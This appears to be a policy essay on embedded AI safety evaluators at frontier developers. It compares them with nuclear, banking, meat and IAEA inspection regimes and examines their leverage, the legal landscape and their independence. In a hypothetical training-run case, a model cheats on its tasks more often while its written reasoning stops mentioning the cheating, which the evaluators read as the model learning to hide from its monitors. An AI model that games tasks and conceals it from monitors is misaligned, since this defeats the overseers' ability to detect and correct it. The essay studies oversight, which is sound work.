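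The IAEA cannot fine a country or close a plant. Its inspectors' findings go to the director general and then to a board of member governments. The board can call on the country to comply and report it to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006. Limits on inspectors' access have also caused failures. Before 1991, inspectors regularly visited declared facilities at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, while Iraq worked secretly in other buildings on the same site. The IAEA later gained wider access in countries that accept an additional agreement.

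The table compares these four systems with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

| | Inspectors' employer | Number on site | What they may see | Strongest sanction | Who decides on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | NRC | At least two | Records, premises and activities, with an employee's access | Closing the plant | NRC |
| Largest US banks | OCC or Federal Reserve | Dozens at the biggest | All the bank's affairs | Closing the bank or removing its executives | The agencies |
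| US slaughterhouses | Department of Agriculture | One to seven on the line | Every part of the plant, at any hour | Withdrawing inspection, which stops production | The department |
| IAEA safeguards | IAEA | Usually visitors | Agreed points and records | Report to the UN Security Council | Board of member governments |
| METR at Anthropic | METR | Six | Roughly what risk-assessment teams see, with exclusions | Critical public report | METR |

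OpenAI's November terms most resemble the IAEA's, because the host has a say in who comes and where they look. But a country that has signed a safeguards agreement is obligated to other governments, while OpenAI is obligated to the evaluators it chose.

### What the inspectors missed at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, the owner of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered a pineapple-sized cavity in the lid of its reactor vessel. Tubes passing through the lid had cracked and leaked cooling water, and boric acid in the water had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining three-sixteenths of an inch thick. The lining was not designed to hold the pressure, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had given way and the backup systems had failed, the reactor core would probably have melted.

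*Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, calls the corrosion the nuclear industry's most serious safety issue since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. It had gone unnoticed for at least four years at a plant with two resident inspectors.

The inspectors had seen plenty of signs. Before 1998, the air coolers around the reactor seldom needed cleaning, but between late 1998 and May 2001 staff cleaned boric acid off them 28 times. Radiation monitors clogged hundreds of times, and their filters collected rust. Until mid-1998, the cooling system's unexplained leakage was at most about 0.06 gallons a minute. After the owner, FirstEnergy, repaired a faulty valve in 1999, the leakage was still 0.15 to 0.25 gallons a minute.

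A FirstEnergy official later reported showing one resident inspector photographs of rust-coloured acid on the reactor lid in 2000. The inspector told GAO that he didn't remember them but wouldn't have thought them significant at the time. He assumed the company would clean the lid before restarting the reactor. FirstEnergy's records indicated that it had, but much of the acid remained. According to NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, the senior resident learned of the deposits early in the 2000 shutdown but neither told his supervisor nor followed up.

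The NRC knew far more about the danger than its resident inspectors did. It had known about boric acid corrosion since at least 1979, and one industry study found that the acid could remove up to four inches of steel a year. In 1993, the agency and the industry considered whether leaking tubes could badly corrode a reactor lid, but decided that somebody would notice the leak before that happened.

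This knowledge did not reach the people who needed it. The residents had little time to read long technical reports, and the regional inspector who oversaw the examination of the lid in 2000 had not heard of the NRC's warnings about corrosion. The regional office had no senior engineer to spare for Davis-Besse during the shutdowns of 1998 and 2000. The residents, in turn, did not fully report the acid and rust to colleagues who might have recognised the problem, because they did not think the signs were important.

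The NRC's written standards made this worse. They allowed plants up to one gallon a minute of unexplained leakage. The leak that did the damage was later estimated at 0.025 gallons a minute. Because the plant's total unexplained leakage was within the limit, inspectors did not pursue it, and from 2000 new rules kept such apparently minor matters out of their reports. The NRC also considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it sent fewer inspectors and asked fewer questions.

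### The shutdown order the NRC dropped

Besides missing the corrosion, the NRC failed to act on a related danger it did recognise, which was that the tubes themselves might be cracked. In spring 2001, a plant in South Carolina had found large cracks running around several of its tubes, which could cause a tube to break off. In August, the NRC asked other high-risk plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy would have had to shut down Davis-Besse for the inspection, and it wanted to wait until a refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002.

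By then the NRC had good reasons to suspect a leak. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked tubes and leaks, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably had them too. In September, NRC staff judged that the plant satisfied only one of the agency's five safety principles, and they later doubted even that one. They drafted an order to shut down the plant. NRC officials thought they needed direct proof to cite the ban on such leaks, which they could get only by shutting down the plant and inspecting it. They therefore based the draft on a potentially hazardous condition, but the agency had no specific guidance on when that justified a shutdown.

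The NRC's own estimate of the risk was higher than the agency generally accepts. It estimated a 1 in 50 chance per year that a cracked tube would cause a serious loss of coolant, and a chance of about 1 in 370 that such a loss would damage the core. Together, these give a chance of core damage of roughly 1 in 18,500 per year. GAO's consultants found the calculation flawed and the result too low.

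At the end of November, the NRC told FirstEnergy that the draft order had gone to its commissioners and asked whether the company could do anything to avert it. The next day, FirstEnergy offered to shut the reactor down by 16 February, run it seven degrees Fahrenheit cooler until then, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling in an accident. One NRC official called the measures "window dressing". The agency accepted them within days and later learned that the operator would also have other duties.

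The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency made the decision in large part to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The agency disputed this. GAO could not resolve the dispute because the NRC had kept no record of the key meetings. Davis-Besse ran until February without an accident, and the NRC later estimated that the lid might have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

Better-trained residents, or a specialist they could call, might have caught the corrosion. But neither would have made much difference to the order, because the officials who dropped it already knew about the probable cracks and had the authority to act. The NRC also rarely ordered operating plants to shut down. By 2004, it had done so only once in 28 years, after finding control-room staff asleep at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987.

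An agency's power can have an effect even when the agency rarely uses it. Because of the draft order, FirstEnergy closed the plant about six weeks earlier than it had planned. After the company found the cavity, the NRC kept the plant closed for two years while FirstEnergy replaced the lid and the plant's management, at a total cost of about $640 million. The NRC could have forced much the same inspection months earlier, but it used its full authority only after the damage was obvious.

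### Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings

Supervisors had documented many of Silicon Valley Bank's problems before it failed. It was not one of the giant banks with dozens of resident examiners, but the Federal Reserve supervised it with the same kinds of findings and enforcement powers. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March 2023, and California's banking regulator closed the bank the next day. When it failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as comparable banks, according to the review that Michael Barr led as the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision.

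Supervisors also failed partly because, as Barr's review concluded, they did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank had become. It had tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. In 2021, they criticised how it managed liquidity (its ability to pay depositors on demand). They did not formally criticise how it modelled interest-rate risk until late 2022, after rising rates had cut the value of its bonds. They were planning to lower its rating for this risk when the bank failed.

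The review separately found that supervisors did too little to make the bank fix the problems they had identified. In 2022, they began preparing a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement in which a bank commits to improvements, but the bank collapsed before they issued it. Staff told the review that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before acting. The NRC had made it similarly hard for itself to act at Davis-Besse by looking for direct proof of a leak, and in both cases the company could carry on as before while officials gathered evidence.

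The length of a list of findings is therefore a poor guide to how safe a company is. A long list may mean that the inspectors are working hard, or that the company has learned it can ignore them. An embedded AI team could likewise end up with a growing list of recommendations that the developer has accepted but not carried out.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

An NRC inspector can compare a leak with a limit, and a meat inspector can condemn a carcass because it has a listed disease. Embedded AI evaluators have few such rules. METR and Redwood could estimate how much of OpenAI's agent traffic was eligible for monitoring, but there is no agreed minimum to compare their estimate with, so a developer could accept it and still deny that anything was wrong.

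Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say in *Frontier AI Auditing* that even the rules for dealing with outside assessors are at an early stage. They propose four levels of assurance for AI audits and think the top two are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level.

An agreed number would not solve this by itself. Davis-Besse's one-gallon leak limit was set in 1973 based on what instruments could measure then, and it led inspectors to ignore a much smaller leak that mattered. A badly chosen minimum for agent monitoring could likewise lead inspectors to overlook a serious risk if a company met it while leaving its most dangerous agents unmonitored. For now, expert judgement may be safer than a premature threshold, but companies can dispute it more easily.

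AI systems also change faster than reactors. The lid at Davis-Besse took years to corrode, so inspectors had several chances to notice, and a three-month-old report would still have described much the same reactor. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes the model or the software around it. They propose that each finding list the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. For example, a finding that a company monitors all its coding agents would lapse when the company introduced a new kind of agent. The evaluators would have to hear about the new agents quickly, which is easier if they work in the building.

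A nuclear plant's operator must also get the NRC's approval before changing the terms of its licence. METR's announced terms don't require Anthropic to get METR's approval before changing a monitor or giving agents new permissions. METR can examine the change, but perhaps only after the agents have started work.

Evaluators may also find it harder to use what they learn at one company to protect another. After the discovery in South Carolina, the NRC and the industry sorted all 69 US reactors of that general type by their risk of cracking, and the NRC required operators of the most vulnerable reactors to respond within 30 days. If METR's team at Anthropic found a fault that OpenAI probably shared, its confidentiality rules might prevent it from warning OpenAI before publishing the finding.

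The largest difference is that METR, Apollo and Transluce are private organisations. Companies pay for most of the NRC's work too, through fees that covered about $546 million of its $626 million budget for 2004, but they cannot end the inspections by refusing to renew a contract. A slaughterhouse has to stop production if it loses its inspectors, whereas Anthropic could carry on training models if METR left.

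Brundage and colleagues still favour private auditors, partly because they do not want to depend entirely on governments having enough technical expertise and moving quickly enough. They would put a non-profit "auditor of auditors" above them, modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of US public companies. The non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. This would give evaluators some of the institutional backing that resident inspectors have, including written standards and someone to check their work. But the non-profit would have power only over the auditors, so it could discipline an evaluator who overlooked a broken monitor but could not order the developer to repair it.

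## What can the team do if the company rejects its findings?

Anthropic readily fixed the subagent bug that David Rein found. A team needs leverage when it asks the company to give up far more, for example by stopping the training of its next model.

Suppose a team is studying a model halfway through a ten-week training run. The model now cheats on its tasks far more often than it did at the start, and its written reasoning no longer mentions the cheating. The team concludes that the model is learning to hide from the monitors, and asks the company to stop the run until someone finds the cause. The head of training disagrees because she expects a later stage of training to remove the cheating, as it did with the previous model. The run uses 100,000 chips at about $2 an hour each, so stopping it would idle $4.8 million of computing a day.

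The team might have six kinds of leverage. From weakest to strongest, they are private persuasion, publication, an executive who must respond to the findings, the board, a government body, and the power to halt the run. A sensible team would probably go to the executive and the board before publishing anything, because both can act within days.

### Persuasion and publication

Charnock and colleagues point out that METR's public report on Rein's exercise describes no formal procedure for cases where Anthropic refuses to fix a problem. Persuasion works best when the company did not know about the problem, but in the training case the company has the same facts as the team and disagrees about what they mean. The team's best hope is a test that both sides accept in advance. For example, the company could put a copy of the latest checkpoint through the later stage of training and see whether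 it still cheats when nobody seems to be looking.

A company can avoid acting on the team's findings without openly rejecting them. It can ask for a larger sample and then a second analysis while the training run continues, and after five weeks the model is finished. The team should therefore ask the company to pause the run during testing. A pause costs much less than abandoning the run, because the company can resume from a saved checkpoint and use the chips for other work in the meantime.

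Publishing the findings alerts others who can put pressure on the company, such as customers, investors, politicians and the researchers it hopes to hire. METR does not need Anthropic's approval to publish, so it could issue a warning before the run ends, but it would have to write and check the warning within the five weeks that remain.

The company can most easily reply that later training will solve the problem. Outsiders cannot test that claim without the checkpoints, and customers cannot put pressure on the company by refusing to buy a model that is not yet on sale. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could publish unresolved disagreements alongside their findings. This might not stop the training run, but it would create a public record of the company's reasons for continuing, which a court or a Senate committee could use if the model later did harm.

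### An executive and the board

Charnock and colleagues would make a senior employee accountable for the response. This could be Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, for example. In the training case, the head of training could no longer settle the matter herself. Someone outside her team would have to explain why the run should continue.

That executive might still have reasons to play the finding down, or too little authority to stop such an expensive run. A company could also give the job to someone who reports to the head of training, or whose bonus depends on the release date. The company would most likely compromise by continuing the run with extra monitoring. That would be reasonable if the problem were a gap in the monitoring, but in this case the model is learning to evade the monitors.

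The board can overrule management. Charnock and colleagues say its value to the team depends on how independent it is and whether it can compel action. The oversight bodies at Anthropic and OpenAI are poorly suited to the training case. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust influences the company mainly by choosing directors, which could easily take longer than five weeks. OpenAI said in 2024 that its Safety and Security Committee could delay a model's release, but that would not stop the training run.

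Directors also get most of their technical information from management. The head of training would tell them the problem was temporary, and few of them could judge whether that was true. The team would need to speak to the directors without management in the room, and the directors would need a budget to pay a second evaluator to repeat the test.

A written warning gives directors a personal reason to take care. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies, whose shareholders can sue directors who knowingly ignore a serious safety risk. Boeing's directors settled such a case over the 737 Max for $237.5 million, although their insurers paid.

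A company can defeat an appeal to the board by delaying until the training run ends. The signatories of the White House accord "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A run with five weeks left in mid-December would finish before that date. Directors may also answer to a controlling shareholder. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes, so he could replace directors who stopped a run against his wishes.

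### A government body or a power to halt

Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators go to the government only in exceptional cases, such as a possible breach of the law or an imminent threat to safety. The evaluators would write a largely unredacted report for officials. Their agreement with the company would specify in advance when they could send it, who would receive it and what they had to leave out. This works if the officials understand the report and have the legal power to act on it. In the training case, the team would struggle to find an American official with clear authority to stop the run.

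The company can block this route by leaving it out of the contract and enforcing the evaluators' confidentiality agreements. Charnock and colleagues expect the route to be hard to establish while embedded assessments are voluntary. They also propose protecting individual evaluators who report serious dangers to the authorities on their own initiative. Existing protection is incomplete. California's SB 53 protects certain developer employees who report catastrophic risks, but METR's staff at Anthropic are not Anthropic employees.

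The company benefits from delay if it can keep training while it disputes the team's findings. Giving the team the power to halt the run would change that, because the company would lose up to $4.8 million each day the run was stopped and would want to settle the dispute quickly.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced such a power for its evaluators, and there are good reasons to hesitate. If the head of training is right, a ten-day stop could waste $48 million, and a team that expected to take the blame might never use its power. (The US nuclear regulator has seldom ordered a working reactor to close.) A company could compromise by letting the team stop a run for 72 hours, at a cost of up to $14.4 million. The run would then resume unless the board or an agency extended the stop.

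A company could still challenge the order in court, split the work into smaller runs that fell outside the rule, or move it to a data centre in another country. If the power covered only release, the company could finish the model and use it internally.

### Ending the agreement

A company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also end the agreement. The team would then lose its laptops and permissions and would have no way to learn whether the run had continued. At most, it would keep any right to publish that outlasts the contract.

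Better terms could make removing the team slower and more conspicuous. If the company had to give 90 days' notice, it could not remove the team before a five-week run finished. The evaluators could also have the right to publish a final report listing every unresolved finding.

Public promises also give some protection. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might punish companies that break the commitments in the accord. But a signatory has promised only to work with an independent evaluator of its choice, so it could dismiss METR and hire someone more agreeable without breaking that promise. A case before the commission would also take far longer than five weeks.

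### The law in December 2026

If a company rejects its safety team's findings, the team's position depends on what the law requires. Most of the measures below produce reports or audits. The European Union's AI Act also lets officials demand answers and restrict a model's sale.

| Measure | Status | Most useful provision for an outside team |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | A board committee that receives evaluators' reports |
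| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Annual independent audit |
| California SB 53 | In force | Fines for developers that break their own safety frameworks |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Prompt reports of safety incidents |
| EU AI Act | In force | Official access to models and power to restrict their sale |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Model evaluations by independent outsiders |
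| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Independent audits |

According to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, which quotes much of the accord, each company promises four layers of oversight. It will monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee ensure that the company fixes any problems. The last layer resembles a duty to respond, but nobody can enforce it directly. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. CNA reports that in early December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January.

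Illinois has the nearest American equivalent to a right of entry. Charnock and colleagues note that SB 315 will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. NPR reported this autumn that no law mandated third-party evaluations, and the Illinois audit is only a partial exception. The auditor will check whether a developer has complied with the state's rules, which include publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Checking compliance is different from judging whether a training run is safe, and a yearly audit could easily miss a ten-week run.

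California's SB 53 mostly requires reports. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months by default. They must also follow their own frameworks, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

A company could therefore make a promise to its evaluators legally binding by writing it into the framework. It might promise to pause any run while the board considers an unresolved warning. But it could later change the framework, as long as it published the new version and its reasons. The fine is also too small to be a strong deterrent, since the run in the example uses $1 million worth of computing every five hours.

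New York's RAISE Act is similar and gives companies 72 hours to report safety incidents. The version the legislature first passed would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced the ban with rules closer to California's.

Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, concern evaluators. The original version of SB 813 would let state-approved private bodies certify developers that applied. The original version of AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. Neither version would require a company to accept an embedded team.

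The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can tell the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine the company up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

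None of this lets the Commission place a team in the company's offices, and its powers mainly concern models on the European market. In the training case, it could threaten to keep the finished model from European customers, but the training run would probably continue.

Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", although the Code allows exceptions, for example when a company has searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025.

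The proposed federal law is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin announced in July. It would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, explain that licensed private organisations would judge whether each framework kept catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. The sponsors also want to replace differing state rules with uniform national standards, so the bill could displace laws such as Illinois's.

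None of the duties in the sponsors' summary includes the power to halt training. The bill will expire with the current Congress in early January, so supporters would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will take over the House at that point, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory testing backed by a power to block deployment. This would give evaluators much more leverage just before a release, when the company is eager to start selling. It would help less during training. If "deployment" meant release to customers, the company could finish the training run and use the model in its own research for months before submitting it for a test. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover internal use as well.

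### Evaluators with the White House behind them

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks the US government should back private evaluators without waiting for Congress. He wants the government to be able to send investigators into a company after an incident. He also wants a few outsiders stationed there permanently to read the company's logs and Slack messages and ask to speak to executives. These outsiders would oversee the whole company, because many of the worst risks come from training decisions it makes long before a release.

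Leicht would use private organisations partly because the government lacks the experts to do the work. Several departments also want control of AI policy, and if one built a team but another won control, the first team's expertise might go to waste. Private evaluators already know the companies' safety staff, who he thinks would stop talking if National Security Agency officials joined their Slack channels. He also dislikes the idea of putting officials inside private companies, as China does, and sees private evaluators as a way to keep the government at a distance.

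The evaluators would have little authority of their own. When something went wrong, a White House official would phone the company's chief executive and tell him to let the evaluators investigate. If the evaluators saw an imminent danger, they could also call an official who could intervene. Leicht calls this "government by phone call". He expects OpenAI and Anthropic to comply because suing would put their stock market listings at risk, and Meta and xAI to comply because they value good relations with the administration. Contracts or an industry standards body could later make the system more formal, and Congress could eventually turn it into law.

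In the training case, METR would phone its contact, who would phone the company. That could happen the same day, much faster than under any of the American laws. But it would only help if the contact sided with METR. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump has pushed back on calls for new AI safety rules and thinks companies should police themselves. The head of training's argument might appeal to him more than METR's.

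The team could contact the White House's AI task force. The task force adopted a charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*), and its members met the accord's signatories on 3 December. What it could do after hearing from the team is less clear. The Cato Institute criticizes the accord for not specifying when, how and on what grounds the government may intervene.

### Objections to government by phone call

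Leicht concedes that his plan "trades one shape of objectionable power concentration for another" and that the current practice of governing by threat is "not precisely constitutional". A president who could order an investigation of a training run with a phone call could do so to harass a company that had criticised him, or could decline to investigate a company that supported him. The evaluators might then end up gathering information for a political dispute.

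The government's existing reviews of AI models have raised similar fears. In June, Trump signed an executive order that sought up to 30 days' access to frontier models before their release. The process is voluntary and creates no licensing requirement, according to Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. But Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned that the government could abuse its role in deciding who gets early access to the strongest models.

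The administration then kept the detailed framework for these reviews private. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (9 September 2026) urged Trump to publish the framework and objected to a confidential process for giving the government priority access. Leicht's plan would be safer if the White House published its grounds for intervening, put each request in writing and let the company appeal. But an appeal could take longer than the rest of the training run, so the company might have to pause training during the appeal.

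Smaller developers have a different complaint. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they were unhappy that the White House discussed the unpublished framework in August with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies. The accord could add to the leading companies' advantage, because its signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. If those standards require a large monitoring department and many evaluators, a start-up with 50 employees may not be able to meet them. Amodei's mandatory tests could create the same problem, since Anthropic has already paid for much of what a new rival would have to build. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors try to avoid this by placing the heaviest duties on the largest developers.

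A voluntary scheme also leaves out any company that chooses not to join. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting in September but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Companies that do take part can still insist on easy terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that they "have all the bargaining power". He wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

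Leicht expects companies to volunteer if they think the government will otherwise force them. That may work while they believe the threat, but a company that comes to doubt it can go back to refusing. Freedman and Hadfield would rather make verification a legal requirement, and they hope this would also let insurers price catastrophic AI risk. Freedman runs Fathom, which has campaigned for such laws. An insurer could then charge a company more for continuing a run against its evaluators' advice. In the training case, a higher premium might worry the finance department even if the evaluators had failed to persuade the head of training.

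## Can evaluators inside a company stay independent of it?

Leverage is useful only if the team is willing to use it against the company. Evaluators might soften a report because the company pays them, they need its permission to come back, they hope to work there, or they have come to trust its staff. Any of these can lead to capture, in which an overseer drifts towards the interests or outlook of the organisation it oversees.

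Removing one of these pressures can leave the others in place. Money and access matter most to the evaluator's organisation, while job prospects and friendships affect its individual researchers. A non-profit can refuse a developer's money, but its researchers may still hope to be hired by that developer.

### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay, Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Faculty will attack models to find their faults, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for this work. Each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation.

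Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a joint consulting practice built around Claude, and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on the model (Anthropic, 2025). According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

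This creates a conflict of interest that would remain even if someone else paid for the evaluation. Suppose Faculty finds that Claude agents sometimes hide their failures from users. Another part of Accenture may be trying to sell a bank a system built on those agents, and could lose the sale if Faculty published the finding.

Accenture also has a reason to want the fault fixed, because a client harmed by Claude might blame the consultancy that recommended it. But a private warning to Anthropic could get the fault fixed without alarming clients. Accenture therefore has less commercial reason to avoid a frank private report than a frank public one.

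Accenture could reduce the conflict by giving Faculty its own budget, keeping evaluators' bonuses separate from sales of Claude services, and leaving publication decisions to people with no stake in those sales. Complete separation would be difficult. HFS Research's *Stress-test Accenture’s end-to-end AI story before it lands on your shortlist* notes that Faculty's founder, Marc Warner, is now Accenture's chief technology officer. He may protect Faculty from pressure elsewhere in Accenture, but he also speaks for its plans to sell more AI-based products.

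Anthropic said it would pay Accenture because of the "importance and urgency of this work", but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. No such source is available yet. Anthropic also values Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI in practice. Urgency is a good reason to pay an evaluator now, but a weaker reason to choose a business partner for the job. Accenture's size may have helped, since the specialist non-profits have so few people.

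METR's work at Anthropic is separate from Accenture's. Anthropic planned to use different evaluators under different funding arrangements, and METR was discussing a pilot that it would fund itself, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. Anthropic named Accenture first, but by mid-October only METR had employee-like access. The Accenture agreement isn't exclusive for either company. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic expects developers to use several evaluators at once and that Accenture will do similar work for other developers.

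Having two evaluators could make both more honest, but only if their work overlaps. If they tested the same monitoring system and only METR reported serious faults, readers would want to know why. However, a second evaluator weakens METR's position, because Anthropic could end METR's access and still say that it hosts outside evaluators.

### What the open letter asks for

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times quotes three minimum conditions: frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them, and it should accept no payment or other reward that depends on its findings.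 Charnock and colleagues, citing the Forum, also list full editorial control and disclosing and managing conflicts of interest.

The table applies these conditions to Anthropic's two main evaluators.

| Condition | Accenture | METR |
|---|---|---|
| No ownership or control by a frontier developer | Meets it | Meets it |
| No other significant business with the developer | Joint business group and large purchases of Claude Code | None reported |
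| No payment that depends on findings | Anthropic pays, but no report links the fee to findings | No payment |
| Full editorial control | Reporting terms unsettled in September | Yes, subject to narrow redactions |
| Disclosure and management of conflicts | Partnership is public, but its management is unclear | Says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives |

Accenture has difficulty meeting the commercial condition, because a partnership that involves training 30,000 people is hard to call insignificant. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* also suggests this difficulty.

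The letter's surprisingly lenient condition on payment allows a developer to pay its evaluator as long as the amount doesn't depend on the findings. That is a reasonable compromise while other money is scarce, but a fixed fee can still influence an evaluator who wants a new contract, because the company can respond to harsh findings by hiring someone else next year.

### Who else could pay?

METR avoids this problem by refusing developers' money. It says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times, and CNBC (2026) reports that OpenAI did not pay it for the Hugging Face investigation. METR can afford to turn down developers' fees because it has other funding: in August 2026 it announced roughly $71 million in commitments, up from $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

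Critics still question METR's independence. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has pointed to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's reported reply addresses money from companies and executives, but not from investors. A donor with a large stake in Anthropic could have much the same interest in a favourable report as an executive. METR could answer this part of the criticism by publishing its major donors' holdings in frontier developers, although some donors might object.

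A rule about money also does not cover other benefits. The $400,000 in credits that OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators were more like laboratory equipment than a fee, but the investigators still relied on the company for them. METR's recent review of Claude Opus 5.5 was also unpaid, but Anthropic had the chance to review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide. That review was covered by a separate agreement from METR's embedded work.

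Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropy an unpredictable and insufficient way to fund the whole field, and proposes that frontier developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, would provide the first money.

If several developers pooled the funding for evaluations, an evaluator would risk less money by offending one of them. Suppose an evaluator hopes to renew a five-year contract worth $60 million, and a harsh report makes renewal 30 percentage points less likely. If one developer provides all the money, the report has an expected cost of $18 million. If six developers split the bill equally, and the offended one can withdraw only its own share, the expected cost falls to $3 million.

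A pool would help much less with findings that all six companies dislike, for example that none of them can safely train its next model on schedule. If the companies' own association chooses which evaluators to fund, it can also favour those who cause the least trouble. A compulsory levy, paid out by a board the companies do not appoint, would be safer. American nuclear plants already pay for much of their regulation through fees they cannot withhold.

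Private investors are another source of money. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, raised $40 million in August, according to CNBC, and has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year. But investors expect the companies they fund to grow, and some of that growth could come from selling to developers.

### Permission to come back

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that, besides the problem of who pays them, auditors who publish an unfavourable report have to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?"

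Unpaid evaluators face the same question, because they cannot work without access. The Hugging Face investigators took no fee from OpenAI, but they said that worrying about discouraging future invitations had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. This is the most direct evidence so far of how an AI company can influence embedded evaluators, even without threatening them.

The company and its evaluators should agree on access before the work begins, as Charnock and colleagues recommend, and the company should not be able to withdraw it over an unwelcome finding. The researchers also suggest a "safe harbor", a promise by the developer not to sue evaluators for good-faith testing within the agreed limits. Without one, a small non-profit might avoid an aggressive test because it could not afford a lawsuit.

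A developer would still need to be able to remove an evaluator who leaked secrets or did poor work. An arbitrator or regulator should decide what counts as a good reason, because the guarantee would offer little protection if the developer alone decided. In a field with few evaluators, a long guarantee can also commit them to one company for years, even if another company becomes more dangerous.

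Contracts can protect evaluators' access to files more easily than their access to employees. In the weeks before OpenAI announced its evaluators, it dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now "afraid to speak". If they are, evaluators could learn less even while keeping every permission in their contract, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

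Developers depend on evaluators too. A company that has publicly promised independent scrutiny would be embarrassed if METR left in protest, and it could not easily find another team with the same reputation. This gives METR more freedom than an unknown evaluator would have. This advantage will shrink as more evaluators enter the field, even though a larger field makes most other safeguards easier to adopt.

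### A future job at the company

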